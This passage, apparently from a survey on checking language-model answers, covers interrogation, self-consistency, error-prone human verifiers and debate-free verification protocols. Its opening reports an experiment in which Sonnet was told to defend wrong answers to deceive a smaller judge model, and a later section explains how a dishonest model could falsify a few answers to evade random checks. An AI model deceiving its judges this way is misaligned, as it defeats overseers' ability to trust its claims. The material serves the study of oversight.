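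The researchers also tested deliberate deception by giving Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and telling it to defend a wrong option. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be chance. These rates of 6% and 9% are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, likely because Sonnet had to lie about every question, including easy ones, while its honest mistakes fell on hard questions, where Haiku probably knew less too. All of these figures are averages over problems and a few ways of arguing, so they don't limit what a model could achieve if someone trained it to fool Haiku.

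Having the same model answer a question several times was about as informative as questioning it. Sonnet gave the same answer in eight independent attempts on 72% of the GPQA questions, and it was right on 91.5% of those. Questioning took three to six model calls instead of eight. The two methods caught partly different mistakes, and answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time.

### A person who sometimes makes mistakes

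People make mistakes even when they follow a sound procedure. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes when they model a person who reviews a claim by asking a language model for details and checking them.

Their main example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has conflicts, such as Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If one of 100 requirements fails and the organiser checks correctly, the probability of finding the failure is 1/100, whatever the language model writes.

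Let q be the largest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. Let c be the smallest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. The check exposes a false claim if it was capable of doing so and the person made no mistake, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). Therefore

Pr[ a false claim passes one check ] ≤ 1 − c(1 − q).

For a Freivalds test, q is 1/2. If the person carries out 99% of tests correctly, a wrong product passes with probability at most 0.505.

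The review keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by this bound, here 0.505, so the score roughly doubles. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the person accepts when the score reaches 20. The score is 15.4 after four passes and 30.4 after five, so the person accepts after the fifth. If the person runs out of time first, they reject the claim.

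The 5% limit holds because the score of a false claim can't rise on average. If the score is 15.4, the next check takes it to 30.4 with probability at most 0.505 and to zero otherwise, so its average is still at most 15.4. The average therefore never rises above the starting value of 1, and the score can reach 20 in at most one in 20 reviews of false claims. The limit still holds if the language model adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far, but the claim has to stay the same, so a changed answer starts a new review.

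Like a fixed verifier's soundness, this guarantee covers every problem and any argument. But c is hard to justify because it must hold for every reply, including accurate ones laid out so that a tired person misreads them. An average success rate from a study with volunteers wouldn't show that it does.

#### Why more checks can hurt

Each extra check is another chance for a true claim to fail, as in the version of Freivalds' test where the language model must reply in every round, but here the person can also make a mistake. If the language model and the person each get a check right 99% of the time, a true claim passes 20 checks only 67% of the time. If the person's time is fixed, more checks also leave less time for each one, so c may fall.

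Zhang and colleagues work through an example with two 20-by-20 matrices. The reviewer wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90%. Both methods use the same total effort and the same calculating tool.

| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices in full | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

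Only a verifier with five tests meets both targets. With four, it would accept a wrong product up to 6.5% of the time, and with six, the guaranteed chance of accepting a right product drops below 90%.

This result depends on the researchers' assumption that the full multiplication has a mental load of 0.20 and each small test a load of 0.010 to 0.014. A formula converts these loads into the chance of a mistake. With a load of 0.10, the full multiplication would meet both targets too, with 3.4% and 96.6%. The comparison also assumes that any slip in the full multiplication leads the reviewer to accept a wrong product. In practice, most slips would give a result that doesn't match the claimed one, and the reviewer would reject it or check again, so the 6.2% is probably far too pessimistic.

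Small checks help only if each has a good chance of finding an error, as a Freivalds test does. In the conference example, if the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 random checks to reach a score of 20, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

Nobody has tested the model with people, and related experiments give reasons for caution. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. In a 2024 study of fact-checking by Si and others, explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

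### A person's judgement as the standard

For some questions, a person's judgement can define the right answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies procedures that consult a person, such as a contract review that asks an expert many questions and combines the answers. A model claims to know the procedure's result, and the aim is to check this claim while asking the expert only a few of the questions.

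Earlier work used debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Chen and colleagues point out that this relies on the two models being equally capable and on one of them being truthful. Their own protocols need only one model. The simplest works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes down every question that the procedure would ask and the expert's answer to each. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
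2. The model proves that the procedure gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the model reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the expert and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the list.

This works if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the answers change. Suppose the procedure asks 10,000 questions, its result tolerates changes to 1% of the answers, and the verifier checks 500 answers. If more than 100 answers are false, the chance that the verifier misses all of them is below 1%. If 100 or fewer are false, the result is still right. With a million questions, 500 checks would still be enough.

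Because it relies on a fingerprint, this version is secure only against models with limited computing power. Another version is secure against any model, but its verifier has to do more work. For a database with a suitable algebraic structure, a further protocol needs only one query.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no such protocol can work for every procedure. If a contract is acceptable only when the expert approves all 10,000 clauses, one false answer can change the result, and 500 random checks would find it only 5% of the time. Taking the majority answer of five experts on each clause wouldn't solve this, because a dishonest model would have to falsify only three of the 50,000 answers, and the verifier would have to check most of them to be confident of finding one.

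The model also needs the expert's answers. The protocols assume that the model can consult the same expert, but an expert who answered all 10,000 questions for the model would save no time. In practice, the model would have to predict the answers. If it predicted 99.9% of them correctly, it would pass all 500 checks only 61% of the time, even when its claimed result was right.

One objection is that soundness then holds only relative to the expert's answers. If the expert overlooks a certain kind of unfair clause, the verifier can work as designed and still accept a proof that an unfair contract is fair. Chen and colleagues reply that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

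This reply works for scattered mistakes. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of answering wrongly, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. The procedure has to tolerate the experts' mistakes as well as any false answers that the verifier misses. If each kind of error could affect up to 1% of the answers, the result must still hold when up to 2% are changed.

The reply doesn't work for mistakes that people share. If all five experts learned the same outdated rule, the majority will be wrong too, and rephrasing the question won't help. This matters less for some questions, such as whether a contract is easy for a client's staff to understand, because the staff's own judgement largely determines the answer. But if the client wants to know whether a court would enforce the contract, the expert's answer is only a prediction, and a valid proof can't make it more accurate.
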